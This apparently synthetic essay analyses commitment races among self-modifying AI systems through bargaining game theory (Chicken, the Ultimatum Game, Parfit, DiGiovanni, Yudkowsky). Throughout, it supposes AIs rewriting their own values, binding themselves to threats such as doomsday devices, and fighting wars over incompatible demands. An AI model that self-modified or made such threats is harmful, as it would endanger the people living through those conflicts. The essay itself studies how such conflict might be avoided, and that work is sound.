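# Whether self-modifying AI systems will avoid destructive commitment races before they become dangerous

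## Commitments, threats and agents that can rewrite themselves

In a commitment race, each agent tries to be the first to bind itself to a demand, so that the others have to adapt to it. A commitment is any step that fixes how an agent will act later, even if acting that way is then against its interest. Trade unions, governments and people buying houses all use commitments. Researchers who study advanced AI worry about software that can change its own values or its own decision procedure, which is the process by which it gets from beliefs and goals to an action. Such a system might bind itself permanently with little effort, and two systems that did so without knowing about each other could lock in a conflict that neither wanted.

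Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, set out the problem in a 2019 post called *The Commitment Races problem*. He wrote that people had been thinking about it in some form since 2009, and he described his claims as vague and weakly held. A year later he added that he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI alignment, objected in the comments under the post. He wrote that races happen only between agents that will in some sense behave like fools when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Kokotajlo took this to imply that any AI smart enough to kill everyone would also be smart enough to stay out of commitment races, and replied that he hoped so but didn't find it obvious. They disagree about whether AI systems will become wise enough to avoid these races before they are powerful enough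 to do harm in them.

### Chicken and the Ultimatum Game

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a road with room for one. Each can swerve or drive straight on. Both prefer winning to a tie, a tie to losing, and losing to a crash. The numbers below are arbitrary except for this order. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
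| **A drives straight** | +1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |

What A should do depends on what A expects of B. With these payoffs, A does better to swerve as soon as A puts the chance of B driving straight above one in a thousand. So B does not have to make A certain of anything; a small doubt will do. Unfortunately the same is true the other way round. The game has two stable outcomes in which one driver yields and the other doesn't, and nothing in the rules picks between them. (There is also a third, in which each driver goes straight at random one time in a thousand.)

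Now suppose B pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where A can see. B can no longer swerve, so A must choose between −1 for swerving and −1,000 for crashing. A swerves, and B wins by having given up the option to swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, each learns of the other's move too late to respond, and they crash.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) states the general principle that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) adds a half-serious application to road traffic. The right of way might go to the first driver who is visibly insured against every contingency. That driver has no reason to avoid an accident, so the other must yield. The other driver cannot respond by buying the same insurance, because no company will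 insure someone facing such an opponent.

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money and decides after seeing the offer will accept any positive amount, so a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount possible. But if the responder binds herself in advance to refuse anything under $9, and the proposer knows it, his best offer is $9. Committing first gives the responder the advantage, even though the proposer makes the first move in the game.

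People do not play the ultimatum game purely to maximize their money. Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed 37 experimental studies in 2004 and found that proposers typically offer around 40 percent of the sum, and that responders often turn down offers below 30 percent. Refusals become rarer when the stakes are high, and they fell towards zero in an Indian experiment with sums of up to 40 weeks' wages.

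### What makes a commitment credible

If a responder merely announces that she will refuse $1, the proposer has reason to doubt her, because both know she would do better to take the dollar once it is offered. A commitment is credible when the agents it is meant to influence can verify it and therefore believe it.

Schelling illustrates commitment with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it, but the buyer wants to pay only $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller can dismiss it as bargaining. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore refuse, and he can prove this to the seller by showing the contract.

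Schelling himself points out a flaw in this scheme. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the third party declines, the seller can threaten to sell the house for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A commitment is therefore only as firm as it is hard to undo, and a contract that someone can renegotiate may not be very hard to undo.

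To influence the other party, a commitment must be visible as well as firm. A buyer who commits to a price without the seller finding out gives up his flexibility for nothing. In Chicken, throwing the steering wheel out of the window achieves nothing if the other driver is blindfolded. Schelling noticed that this can favour a party who is known to be unable to receive messages, because nobody can deter that party by committing first. He also described two people bargaining by post, where each is bound on signing, before the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible terms, in which case the sale fails.

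Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. In Schelling's example, a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. This gives some reason to doubt that greater intelligence alone will protect an agent in bargaining, though it is far from proving that it won't.

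People are rather bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride* who devotes his life to avenging his murdered father. Even he could not have made a lifelong commitment on a whim, whereas an AI could "just alter the code". The AI could also change the code back, but it may see no reason to if the change altered its values or its decision procedure. A person can come to regret an oath, but an AI that has made keeping the oath one of its goals would judge any proposal to drop it by that goal.

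Kokotajlo also expects software's commitments to be more believable than people's, above all where agents predict one another by reasoning about how the other thinks, since that leaves no room for bluffing. This is the weaker of his two claims, and he argues it in a couple of lines. An opponent would need to see the program that is actually running rather than a copy made for show. And in a neural network, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, there may be no line of code that states the commitment. So it could be easier for a system to bind itself than to prove that it has done so. That would be the worst combination, because the system would be stuck with a commitment that deterred no one.

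### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo thinks that a particular kind of agent, which he calls a "consequentialist", gets caught in commitment races. He uses the word more narrowly than usual, to mean an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions and ignores how its options came about. Such an agent treats a bad choice the same way whether it arose through bad luck or because someone deliberately created it.

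He describes these agents as both bullies and cowards. A narrow consequentialist will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, because once the threat has been made, yielding has better consequences than resisting. Two such agents each have a reason to commit first, since each knows that the other will adapt.

Reputation partly limits this. Even a narrow consequentialist will refuse to hand over its lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying later, and in ordinary life, as Kokotajlo grants, that consideration usually prevails. It stops working when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, or when few others are watching.

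Consequentialism in ethics is different from this narrow sense. It is a family of views on which actions matter morally insofar as they produce good or bad outcomes. An agent that wants only paperclips can be a narrow consequentialist with no moral aims. Conversely, a person who holds a consequentialist moral theory may keep promises out of habit, resent extortion and refuse to pay a blackmailer without calculating the consequences. Kokotajlo admits that his definition is fuzzy, but he rules out counting obedience to a moral law as a "consequence", which would make everybody a consequentialist.

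### Decision theories and updatelessness

A decision theory is a general rule for rational choice, and agents with quite different decision procedures may share the same theory. Two decision theories are standard.

An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the act it expects to cause the best results, and treats as fixed whatever the act cannot influence. If another agent has already predicted its choice, that prediction is one of the fixed facts.

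An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world, so it picks the act that it would most like to learn it had performed. If a near-copy faces the same choice, the agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

Both kinds of agent have trouble with a puzzle known as counterfactual mugging. Someone the agent trusts tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. On tails, he works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and if so he hands over $1,000. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth

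½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

while being the sort that refuses is worth nothing. An agent of either kind would therefore gladly commit in advance to paying. If it has no chance to commit, however, it refuses once it sees heads, because by then the $100 buys nothing.

An updateless agent pays without needing a separate act of commitment, because it follows the policy that looked best from its prior, meaning the beliefs it held before it learned some piece of information (here, how the coin landed). Updatelessness comes in degrees, since an agent may set aside some kinds of facts and act on others.

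The coin could be replaced by a mathematical fact that the agent has not yet worked out, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that expects to play this version has a reason not to calculate the digit, even though knowing it might be useful for other purposes. So what an agent learns by reasoning, without any new observations, can leave it worse off.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. The agent gets the benefit of having committed in situations it never specifically thought about, but it is also stuck with whatever its prior got wrong. When he first came across the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he writes that he is now glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

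### Parfit's threat-fulfiller and threat-ignorer

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked what would happen if self-interested people could choose their own dispositions. He imagined a population in which everyone is transparent, so that nobody can deceive anyone else, and in which nobody ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. Parfit supposed that cheap and accurate lie detectors might one day make people roughly that transparent.

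Parfit separates threats from warnings. If I say that I will do something unless you comply, and doing it would hurt you but not me, that is a warning. If it would hurt us both, it is a threat. In the population he imagines, threats are useless at first, since everyone can see that the speaker will not carry them out. Then somebody turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats but is otherwise as self-interested as before. Because people now believe him, he can demand the largest share of any joint project, and much more if he is ruthless. The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats even when doing so will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller who can see this has no motive to threaten him.

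Parfit tests the defence with a story about two people who share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to blow up the island. Killing him would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he keeps dialling a secret number. The slave then visibly turns himself into a threat-ignorer, which ends his slavery. By bad luck, the threat-fulfiller momentarily forgets this change and threatens to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut he has just picked. The threat-ignorer refuses, and the threat-fulfiller sets off the bomb.

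Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition, because it brought a large and almost certain gain at a small risk. But acting on it was still irrational, because the refusal was disastrous for the man and helped nobody. Parfit calls such a person "rationally irrational".

David Gauthier, a philosopher who wanted to show that keeping one's agreements is rational, disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is beneficial to have. He at first accepted that the islander should refuse and die, but later amended his account so that people need not keep a disposition once it has turned out to make their lives worse. In response, Parfit (2001) changed the story in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. In the new version, being a threat-ignorer saved the islander's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition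 has benefited him overall, so under Gauthier's amended account he should still hold on to the coconut and die just before he would have been rescued.

Parfit's verdict on that single act is hard to reject, but it is less reassuring about an agent that rewrites itself. The islander might still overcome his disposition at the last moment, and Parfit thinks that would be rational, but a program that has replaced its decision procedure may have nothing left in it that would try to.

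In an appendix to the 1984 book, Parfit works out what happens when everyone in a population of ordinary self-interested people changes. The first to become a threat-fulfiller gains a great deal, but his threats lose their force as others become threat-ignorers. Once everyone has changed, nobody is better off than at the start, and everyone runs the added risk that somebody will make a threat by mistake. Yet each person does better to change whatever the others do, so a series of sensible individual choices can leave the whole population worse off.

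Parfit allows one exception. If one person's change would cause everyone else to make the same change, nobody would gain by going first. He sets this aside as unlikely in a large society, but it is more plausible for a handful of AI systems that can predict one another well.

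## How a commitment race starts and how it ends in conflict

A commitment race can start when two agents might later want the same thing and each expects the other to adapt to any commitment already in place. Each then has a reason to commit first, like the drivers in the game of Chicken.

Each agent also has a reason to wait before committing. Another year of thought might show it that its idea of a fair share is unusual, or that its likely opponents have little to lose from a fight. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh this against the advantage of speed. He thinks they will still bind themselves too soon, because both sides benefit if both stop to learn, but only one side benefits from going first.

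He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns over a growing pot of money. On each turn, a player can take the larger part of the pot and end the game, or pass and let the pot grow. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to take the money one turn before the other does, and each can foresee that the other wants the same. By the usual reasoning, the first player therefore takes the pot at once, while it is still small. In a commitment race, the pot corresponds to the agents' knowledge of the world and of each other, which would have grown if they had waited to commit.

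Each agent then binds itself without knowing what the other has done. This can happen even if one commits two years after the other, because neither can adapt to a commitment it doesn't know about.

Human negotiators whose demands are incompatible can often back down, but agents that have rewritten themselves may be unable or unwilling to. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI each submit a program to a central server at the same time. One program demands a 50 percent share whatever happens, and the other demands 80 percent and sets off a doomsday device if refused. The demands add up to 130 percent, so the device goes off. The second agent presumably included the device to make the other yield, and it might have worked on an opponent that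 could read the program before choosing its own.

Whether a commitment race ends in conflict depends largely on whether the agents can back down. In the economic models that Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) summarise in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, two sides normally reach an efficient agreement if each can revoke its commitment at a loss known to both, and commitments affect only who gets how much. Delay and breakdown occur when chance partly determines whether a commitment holds, and when revoking it brings a large loss or is impossible.

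### A worked example

Suppose each agent in a game of Chicken can either commit to driving straight or wait and see. An agent that waits will swerve if it finds that the other has committed. If both wait, both yield and get 3 each. A lone committed agent gets 5 and the one that yields to it gets 1. A crash costs each of them 20. From one agent's point of view, the payoffs are:

| | The other has committed | The other has not |
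| --- | --- | --- |
| **Commit** | −20 | 5 |
| **Wait** | 1 | 3 |

Let *q* be the probability that the agent gives to the other having already committed. Committing is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, and waiting is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. Committing is better when

5 − 25*q* > 3 − 2*q*,

which means when *q* is below 2/23, or about 9 percent.

If each agent puts *q* at 5 percent, each expects 3.75 from committing and only 2.9 from waiting. So both commit, and both lose 20. Their arithmetic is right, but each misjudges what the other will do, because the other reasons the same way.

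Noticing the symmetry would not help an agent much in deciding whether to commit. If it expects the other agent to commit, it should wait. But if the other agent reasons the same way and also waits, the first would have done better to commit.

Things go much better if beliefs are accurate. Suppose each agent commits with probability 2/23 and each knows this about the other. Then committing and waiting are worth the same, so neither has a reason to change. Both commit, and crash, less than 1 percent of the time. On average each gets about 2.83, which is only a little worse than the 3 they would get if commitments were impossible. (There are also two stable outcomes in which one agent always commits and the other always waits, and in those they never crash.)

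Milder conflicts make the race more harmful in this example. If each agent loses 2 in a crash instead of 20, an agent gains by committing whenever *q* is below 40 percent. When both commit 40 percent of the time, they crash 16 percent of the time, and the average payoff falls to 2.2. Each crash does a tenth of the damage, but crashes are about twenty times as frequent. These figures count only the agents' own losses. An AI system that cares little about cities or people might consider a war minor even if it is ruinous for everyone living through it.

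Raising the penalty for a crash to 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.2 percent. That strongly deters an agent with roughly accurate beliefs about its opponent, but an agent that feels sure enough that its opponent will back down will commit anyway, so a crash is still possible. The obvious way for an agent to form accurate beliefs is to learn about its opponent, but the race gives it a reason not to.

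### Logical time

Suppose that B binds itself on Monday and A on Friday. If B predicted on Monday what A would do and shaped its own commitment to fit, A got the advantage of moving first even though it committed later. Logical time orders agents by who reasons about whom. A comes earlier in logical time if B's choice depends on B's reasoning about A while A pays no attention to B. Kokotajlo pictures each agent on its own timeline, learning about others as it goes and giving way to whatever commitments it has learned of so far.

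Game theorists already use "simultaneous" in a similar way. As *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains, two moves are simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if the moves are hours apart. If one player knows the other's choice before choosing, the moves are sequential. Programs that can read each other's code make a third arrangement possible, in which each tries to base its choice on the other's.

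Two programs that each tried to simulate the other completely before choosing would never finish, but other designs avoid this. For example, a program can search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. However, more than one outcome is often consistent with both programs' predictions, and somebody has to specify which one a program should look for. In Chicken, "A goes straight and B swerves" is consistent, and so is the reverse, so being able to read each other's code doesn't settle which program swerves.

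An agent can lose money merely by thinking about its opponent. Suppose A is a fairly simple program that settled long ago on demanding $9 out of $10, and B is a far better reasoner. B examines A and works out that A will never budge, so B's best choice is to take the remaining $1. If B had been known to be incapable of this reasoning, A's stubbornness could not have influenced B, and A (or whoever wrote A) would have had less reason to adopt it. B's skill at prediction, which helps it almost everywhere else, has lost it most of the money. B is like the agent that is better off not calculating the trillionth digit of pi, except that the dangerous fact here is about another agent.

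This could tempt B to stop thinking early and bind itself while it still knows little about A. But B can't easily tell in advance which thoughts will hurt it. Studying game theory helps an agent choose a sensible commitment, but it also teaches the agent what other students of game theory are likely to demand. Kokotajlo points out that no real agent can see everything that follows from what it knows, so each has to decide how long to think before it commits. He expects the pressure to commit early to be greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents never communicate and interact only by predicting one another. There, others may be predicting and responding to an agent's thoughts about whether to commit.

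### Two definitions of bullying

Kokotajlo gives an example in which both AIs mean only to defend themselves. Each thinks for a while about game theory and then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

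Both solutions are respectable rules for how two parties should share the gains from a deal. The Nash solution picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got.

For example, suppose the two parties' utilities can add up to at most 10, and both get zero if talks fail. Suppose also that the second party can never get more than 5, perhaps because it can use only so much of the resource. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two utilities, which gives (5, 5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides utility in proportion to the most each party could get. Those maximums are 10 and 5, so the first party gets twice as much as the second, or about (6.67, 3.33).

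If the first party follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, it demands 6.67 and regards anything above 3.33 for the second party as bullying. If the second party follows Nash, it demands 5 and regards anything above 5 for the first party as bullying. Their demands total 11.67 when only 10 is available, and each party sees the other make a demand it has committed to punishing.

Without the cap on the second party's utility, both rules would have given (5, 5). The cap removes only outcomes that Nash's rule would not have selected anyway, so that rule's result stays the same. But it also lowers the most the second party could get, which shifts the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. An AI could therefore test its rule on any number of symmetrical problems without finding a case where the two rules differ.

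If the parties swap rules, the first demands 5 and the second demands 3.33, leaving 1.67 unclaimed. So disagreeing about fairness does not always lead to conflict. An agent that chose its rule before knowing which side of the bargain it would be on might happen to avoid conflict. One that chose after seeing the actual problem would be tempted to pick the rule that gave it more, and if both agents did that, they would clash.

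There is some evidence that people who can bind themselves do rather well. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros in a version of the Ultimatum Game, where a failure to agree left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one treatment, both players could first make binding commitments without seeing each other's. The researchers' preferred prediction for players who care only about money was that responders would commit to 10 euros and proposers wouldn't commit. Instead, both sides committed to roughly half. By the late rounds they wasted almost nothing, while people playing the ordinary Ultimatum Game still lost a noticeable amount to rejected offers.

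The experiment is encouraging about commitments in general, but it tells us less about Kokotajlo's two AIs. Half of 12 euros is an obvious number, whereas the two AIs don't find the same number obvious. The players also had many rounds, with a new partner each time, to learn what people usually demand, while an agent that binds itself permanently before its first encounter has no chance to learn this.

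### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

Real agents would have more options than to commit or wait. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, describes a setting that includes some of these options. He imagines two AIs, Alice and Bob, who want the same resource, such as computing power, the proceeds of a lawsuit or influence over an AI they are training together. Their dealings have two phases, divided by a moment he labels T.

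After T, Alice and Bob bargain. Each credibly reports what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree, which might be to leave the resource alone or to start a fight. If their demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, say 50 percent for Alice and 70 percent for Bob, each does what it said it would do if they failed to agree.

Before T, each agent decides how it will bargain. DiGiovanni calls the whole procedure a program, and a program can take the other agent's program into account. For example, Alice's program might be to demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands, and otherwise to accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. T is the first time at which both agents know which single program the other has committed to, not a deadline set in advance.

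Agents therefore make most of their strategic choices before T. An agent can prepare, for instance by thinking more or developing better ways to make its commitments verifiable. It can also make a partial commitment, which restricts its eventual program without settling it. For example, it might hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, or write a norm of impartial bargaining into a document that others can audit. An agent could thus rule out the deals it fears most and leave the rest until it knows more, but it would have to identify those deals early.

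Finally, an agent can open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, such as a server that both sides trust. Alice might want to close hers if she has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet prove that she will follow it. Until she can, Bob might commit to a high demand in the hope that she will see it and adapt. If she visibly stops listening, he has less to gain from that commitment. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because Bob might close his channel too.

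Conflict can also come from a delay in verification. In another of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, each of two AIs can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before seeing the other's, so together they demand 120 percent. The Center considers letting each AI revoke its demand if it finds that the two conflict, but an opponent that knew about this option could exploit it by demanding more.

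How often a delay leads to a clash depends on how fast the agents act. Suppose, using invented timings, that each AI locks in its demand at a random moment within the same hour, unless it has already verified the other's demand. If verification takes six minutes, both lock in about 19 percent of the time. If the AIs decide ten times faster, so that both choose within the same six minutes, but verification still takes six minutes, they clash every time. Faster self-modification is therefore dangerous if verification does not speed up with it.

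Bob could avoid all this by waiting until he had seen Alice's program. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni's 2026 follow-up, explains why Bob might prefer not to wait. Suppose that Alice registers her program on a trusted server, and that the program can tell whether Bob looked at it before locking in his own. If he did look, he probably meant to adjust his demands to hers, which is some evidence that he will concede. So Alice has a reason to make her program demand more if Bob has looked. Bob can foresee that looking would remove the risk of a fight but would probably get him a worse deal. Depending on what he values and how he rates his chances in a fight, he may prefer to commit without looking.

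DiGiovanni thinks this kind of account is better than saying that Bob wants to move first in logical time, which he regards as a rule of thumb that can mislead. Suppose Alice offers an arrangement that would make any fight less damaging to both of them. Someone who thought only about who moves first might conclude that Bob should ignore the offer, since responding would mean moving second. But learning about an offer doesn't necessarily harm Bob. It harms him if Alice's program would treat him worse for having learned about it, which depends on the particular case.

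For simplicity, DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information, such as secret knowledge of its own military strength. He also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers, both of which might make conflict less likely. He does not assume that Alice and Bob have accurate beliefs about each other. Alice can study how Bob bargained in the past, but the stakes may have been much smaller then, and Bob may have since changed his mind about other agents, so it isn't clear how she should extrapolate. Accurate beliefs kept crashes below 1 percent in the game of Chicken above, so dropping that assumption makes a large difference.

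### Oversights and considered demands

An agent may commit to something because it overlooked a possibility, or it may consider everything relevant and decide to gamble. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that people who dismiss commitment races often have the oversight in mind, and that the gamble is the more fundamental problem.

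Kokotajlo's story of the two AIs could describe either an oversight or a deliberate gamble. The AI that follows Nash may never have come across the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In that case more reflection would have helped it, and it might still be able to recover if it had left itself room to do what a wiser version of itself would have committed to. Or it may have known both solutions. Then it would be hard to say what it had overlooked, since it saw that Nash would give it 5 instead of 3.33, judged that most opponents would accept this, and decided that the remaining risk was worth taking.

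A choice is good *ex ante* if it was the best one given what the agent knew at the time, and good *ex post* if it turned out better than the alternatives. Costly conflict is always a failure ex post, because there was some deal that both sides would have preferred. DiGiovanni argues that even very intelligent agents may fight, because both may have made the best choice ex ante, like the two drivers who each put the chance of the other committing at 5 percent. He also argues that making both agents updateless doesn't remove this problem, because if each refuses to take account of the other's demands, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and they may start from different priors.

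He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, which makes fair demands safer. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but that we can't be confident of this for every AI whose values differ from ours. He imagines an AI called Clippy that is very sure its opponent will back down and doesn't mind fighting much. In the Chicken example, this means a low *q* and a low cost of crashing, the two things that make committing attractive.

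Intelligence should make an agent less prone to oversights, but it is less clear that it will stop the agent from taking a gamble that its own beliefs and values recommend. Kokotajlo's worry involves both problems, because an agent in a hurry to commit has less time to notice what it has missed and to correct its picture of other agents.

### Blindfolds

A commitment works only if the other side sees it, so a simple defence would be to refuse to look. If both drivers in Chicken wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the steering wheel, and the race seems never to start. A driver could also add a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, and so react to what the other car does without learning whether its steering wheel is still attached.

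But a blindfold deters the other driver only if that driver knows about it. Putting one on is thus a commitment to act on one's prior beliefs whatever the other driver does, and drivers can race to make that commitment. A driver who sees that the other is blindfolded, and expects them to go straight, had better swerve.

Two blindfolded drivers still have to choose between swerving and going straight. Each has only a prior about what the other will do, and they will crash if both are too confident that the other will swerve. The scanner doesn't solve this problem, because a driver who is known to react to the other car can lose to one who is known to be unable to react. The best equipment depends on what the other driver is likely to have brought, which each driver again has to guess.

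The defence is even weaker for agents that predict each other. An agent can decline to simulate its opponent, but it can't stop the opponent from simulating it and seeing that it is no longer paying attention.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. One party claims a share of a pie, and the other sees only a noisy signal of the claim before accepting or rejecting it. The responder can't always accept, because the claimant would then take even more than the whole pie. So the responder rejects whenever the signal looks too high, which sometimes happens by bad luck. This causes occasional conflict, even though both parties know each other's preferences and could divide the pie in any way. Announcing that the claim is modest doesn't help the claimant, because a greedy claimant would announce the same thing.

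They fight more often when the signal is noisier. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Wolitzky's equations imply conflict in about 5 percent of cases when the typical error is a tenth of the pie, and in about 30 percent when it is half the pie. Yet when the two parties take turns making claims, each does better if it sees the other's claims less clearly, as long as its own claims are clear to the other. Wolitzky suggests that a firm might profit from having skilled lawyers, who write clear offers, and a busy chief executive who is known not to read the replies.

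## The case that capable agents stay out of the race

Yudkowsky's doubts about commitment races grew out of his doubts about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under causal decision theory, two players who meet only once both defect, even if both are perfectly rational and each knows the other is. He didn't believe that two superintelligent minds could find nothing better, so he looked for a decision theory under which they would cooperate. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, he recommended the same suspicion towards commitment races. It would be strange if whichever brilliant agent committed first got $9 out of $10, and stranger still if a less intelligent one won because it had stopped thinking sooner.

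Suspicion alone is not proof, but Yudkowsky also described how an agent could behave so that others would gain nothing by committing first.

### Refusing just often enough

Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one has committed to demanding $6. The other thinks $5 each is fair. If she always gives in, anyone who can predict this will demand $6 or even $9. If she never accepts less than $5, she gets nothing whenever she meets someone who thinks her fair share is even a cent less.

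Yudkowsky argues that she should accept the $6 demand with a probability just under 5/6. The demander then expects just under $5 (5/6 × $6), so it would have done slightly better by asking for half.

More generally, let *F* be the share that the responder thinks is fair for the demander, and let *D* be some larger demand. She accepts with a probability just under *F*/*D*, so the demander expects just under *F* however much it asks for. With *F* at $5, the figures are roughly these:

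| Demand | Chance that she accepts | Demander expects | Responder expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The responder bears almost the whole cost of the disagreement. Facing a demand for $6, she expects about $3.33, compared with $5 from a fair split and $4 from giving in. Her willingness to refuse therefore costs her about 67 cents on average, which makes sense only if it leads other agents to demand less.

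Yudkowsky thinks it would. The chance of acceptance depends on the size of the demand, not on when or how firmly the demander committed to it. An agent that committed to demanding $6 long before the responder existed still expects just under $5. If every responder behaved like this, no agent would have a reason to rush to commit. DiGiovanni calls this kind of strategy the Fair Policy. But he and Martín Soto, another researcher on conflict between AI systems, object that a demander could just as well adopt a policy of penalising anyone who holds out for $5.

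In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests a formula for "just under" in which the responder accepts a demand of *D* dollars with probability (5/*D*)^1.01. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, the demander's expected gain falls slowly as its demand rises, from about $4.99 for a demand of $6 to $4.97 for a demand of $9. He keeps the decline small because the other agent may honestly have a different idea of fairness, and refusing more often would then waste more money.

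Refusing is also much milder than retaliating. Kokotajlo's two AIs with different ideas of bullying went to war because each had bound itself to punish the other heavily. Yudkowsky wrote that he is "not locked into warfare with things that demand $6 instead of $5." When the AIs had 10 units to share, one demanded 6.67 and the other thought the first should get at most 5. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the second AI would accept the demand just under 75 percent of the time. They would fail to agree about one time in four, which is wasteful but much better than certain war.

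This approach works less well when failing to agree means a crash. In the earlier Chicken example, drivers who both yielded got 3 each, a lone committed driver got 5, and a crash gave each of them −20. If an opponent has visibly committed to driving straight and the driver swerves with probability *p*, the opponent averages 5*p* − 20(1 − *p*). This is less than the 3 from both yielding as long as *p* is below 92 percent. So that committing doesn't benefit the opponent, the driver should swerve slightly less than 92 percent of the time. She then averages about −0.68, compared with 1 if she always swerved and −20 if she never did.

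If a crash means a loss of 1,000, a crash probability of about 0.2 percent is enough to make the commitment unprofitable. The rule therefore requires very little risk when the stakes are very high. Still, if an opponent commits anyway, perhaps by mistake, the chance of a crash is about one in 500.

### How many others give in

Whether a greedy demand pays also depends on how other opponents respond. Against an opponent using Yudkowsky's formula, the demander loses only about a cent on average by asking for $6, so it will come out ahead if even one opponent in a hundred always gives in.

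In a similar example from Yudkowsky, most responders accept an offer of $3 70 percent of the time, which leaves the proposer with $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90 percent of the time, proposers do better to offer everyone $3. The remaining responders can restore the deterrent by refusing more often. For instance, if a fifth of all responders always give in, the others must lower their acceptance rate for a $9 demand from 56 percent to 44 percent. But once more than five in nine always give in, the $9 demand pays even if everyone else always refuses. Kokotajlo makes the converse point that bullying becomes a bad strategy for an agent that expects most others to resist.

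People seem to do something like this without any theory. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, where a proposer offered a responder part of $10, responders accepted 96 percent of $5 offers, 79 percent of $4 offers and 45 percent of $3 offers. A proposer could expect to keep $4.80 on average by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and only $3.15 by offering $3. Responders were much more willing to accept $2 when they knew the rules prevented the proposer from offering more, which suggests they were reacting to the proposer's choice as well as to the money.

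However, participants who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check their first intuitions, accepted about 92 percent of $4 offers. A proposer facing them would expect $5.52 from offering $4 and only $4.95 from offering half, so the more reflective people were easier to exploit. This is only one experiment with small sums, but it hardly supports the idea that better reasoners are harder to bully.

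### Conceding in steps

Yudkowsky worked out an earlier version of the idea for agents that can bargain over many possible outcomes. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he imagines two programs, A and B, that can read each other's code and are about to play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

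Suppose B will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth if A cooperates in all four. This would give A 9 points and B 14. Yudkowsky thinks A should refuse, even though it would get only 8 points without a deal, because otherwise every program that read A's code would insist on the same terms.

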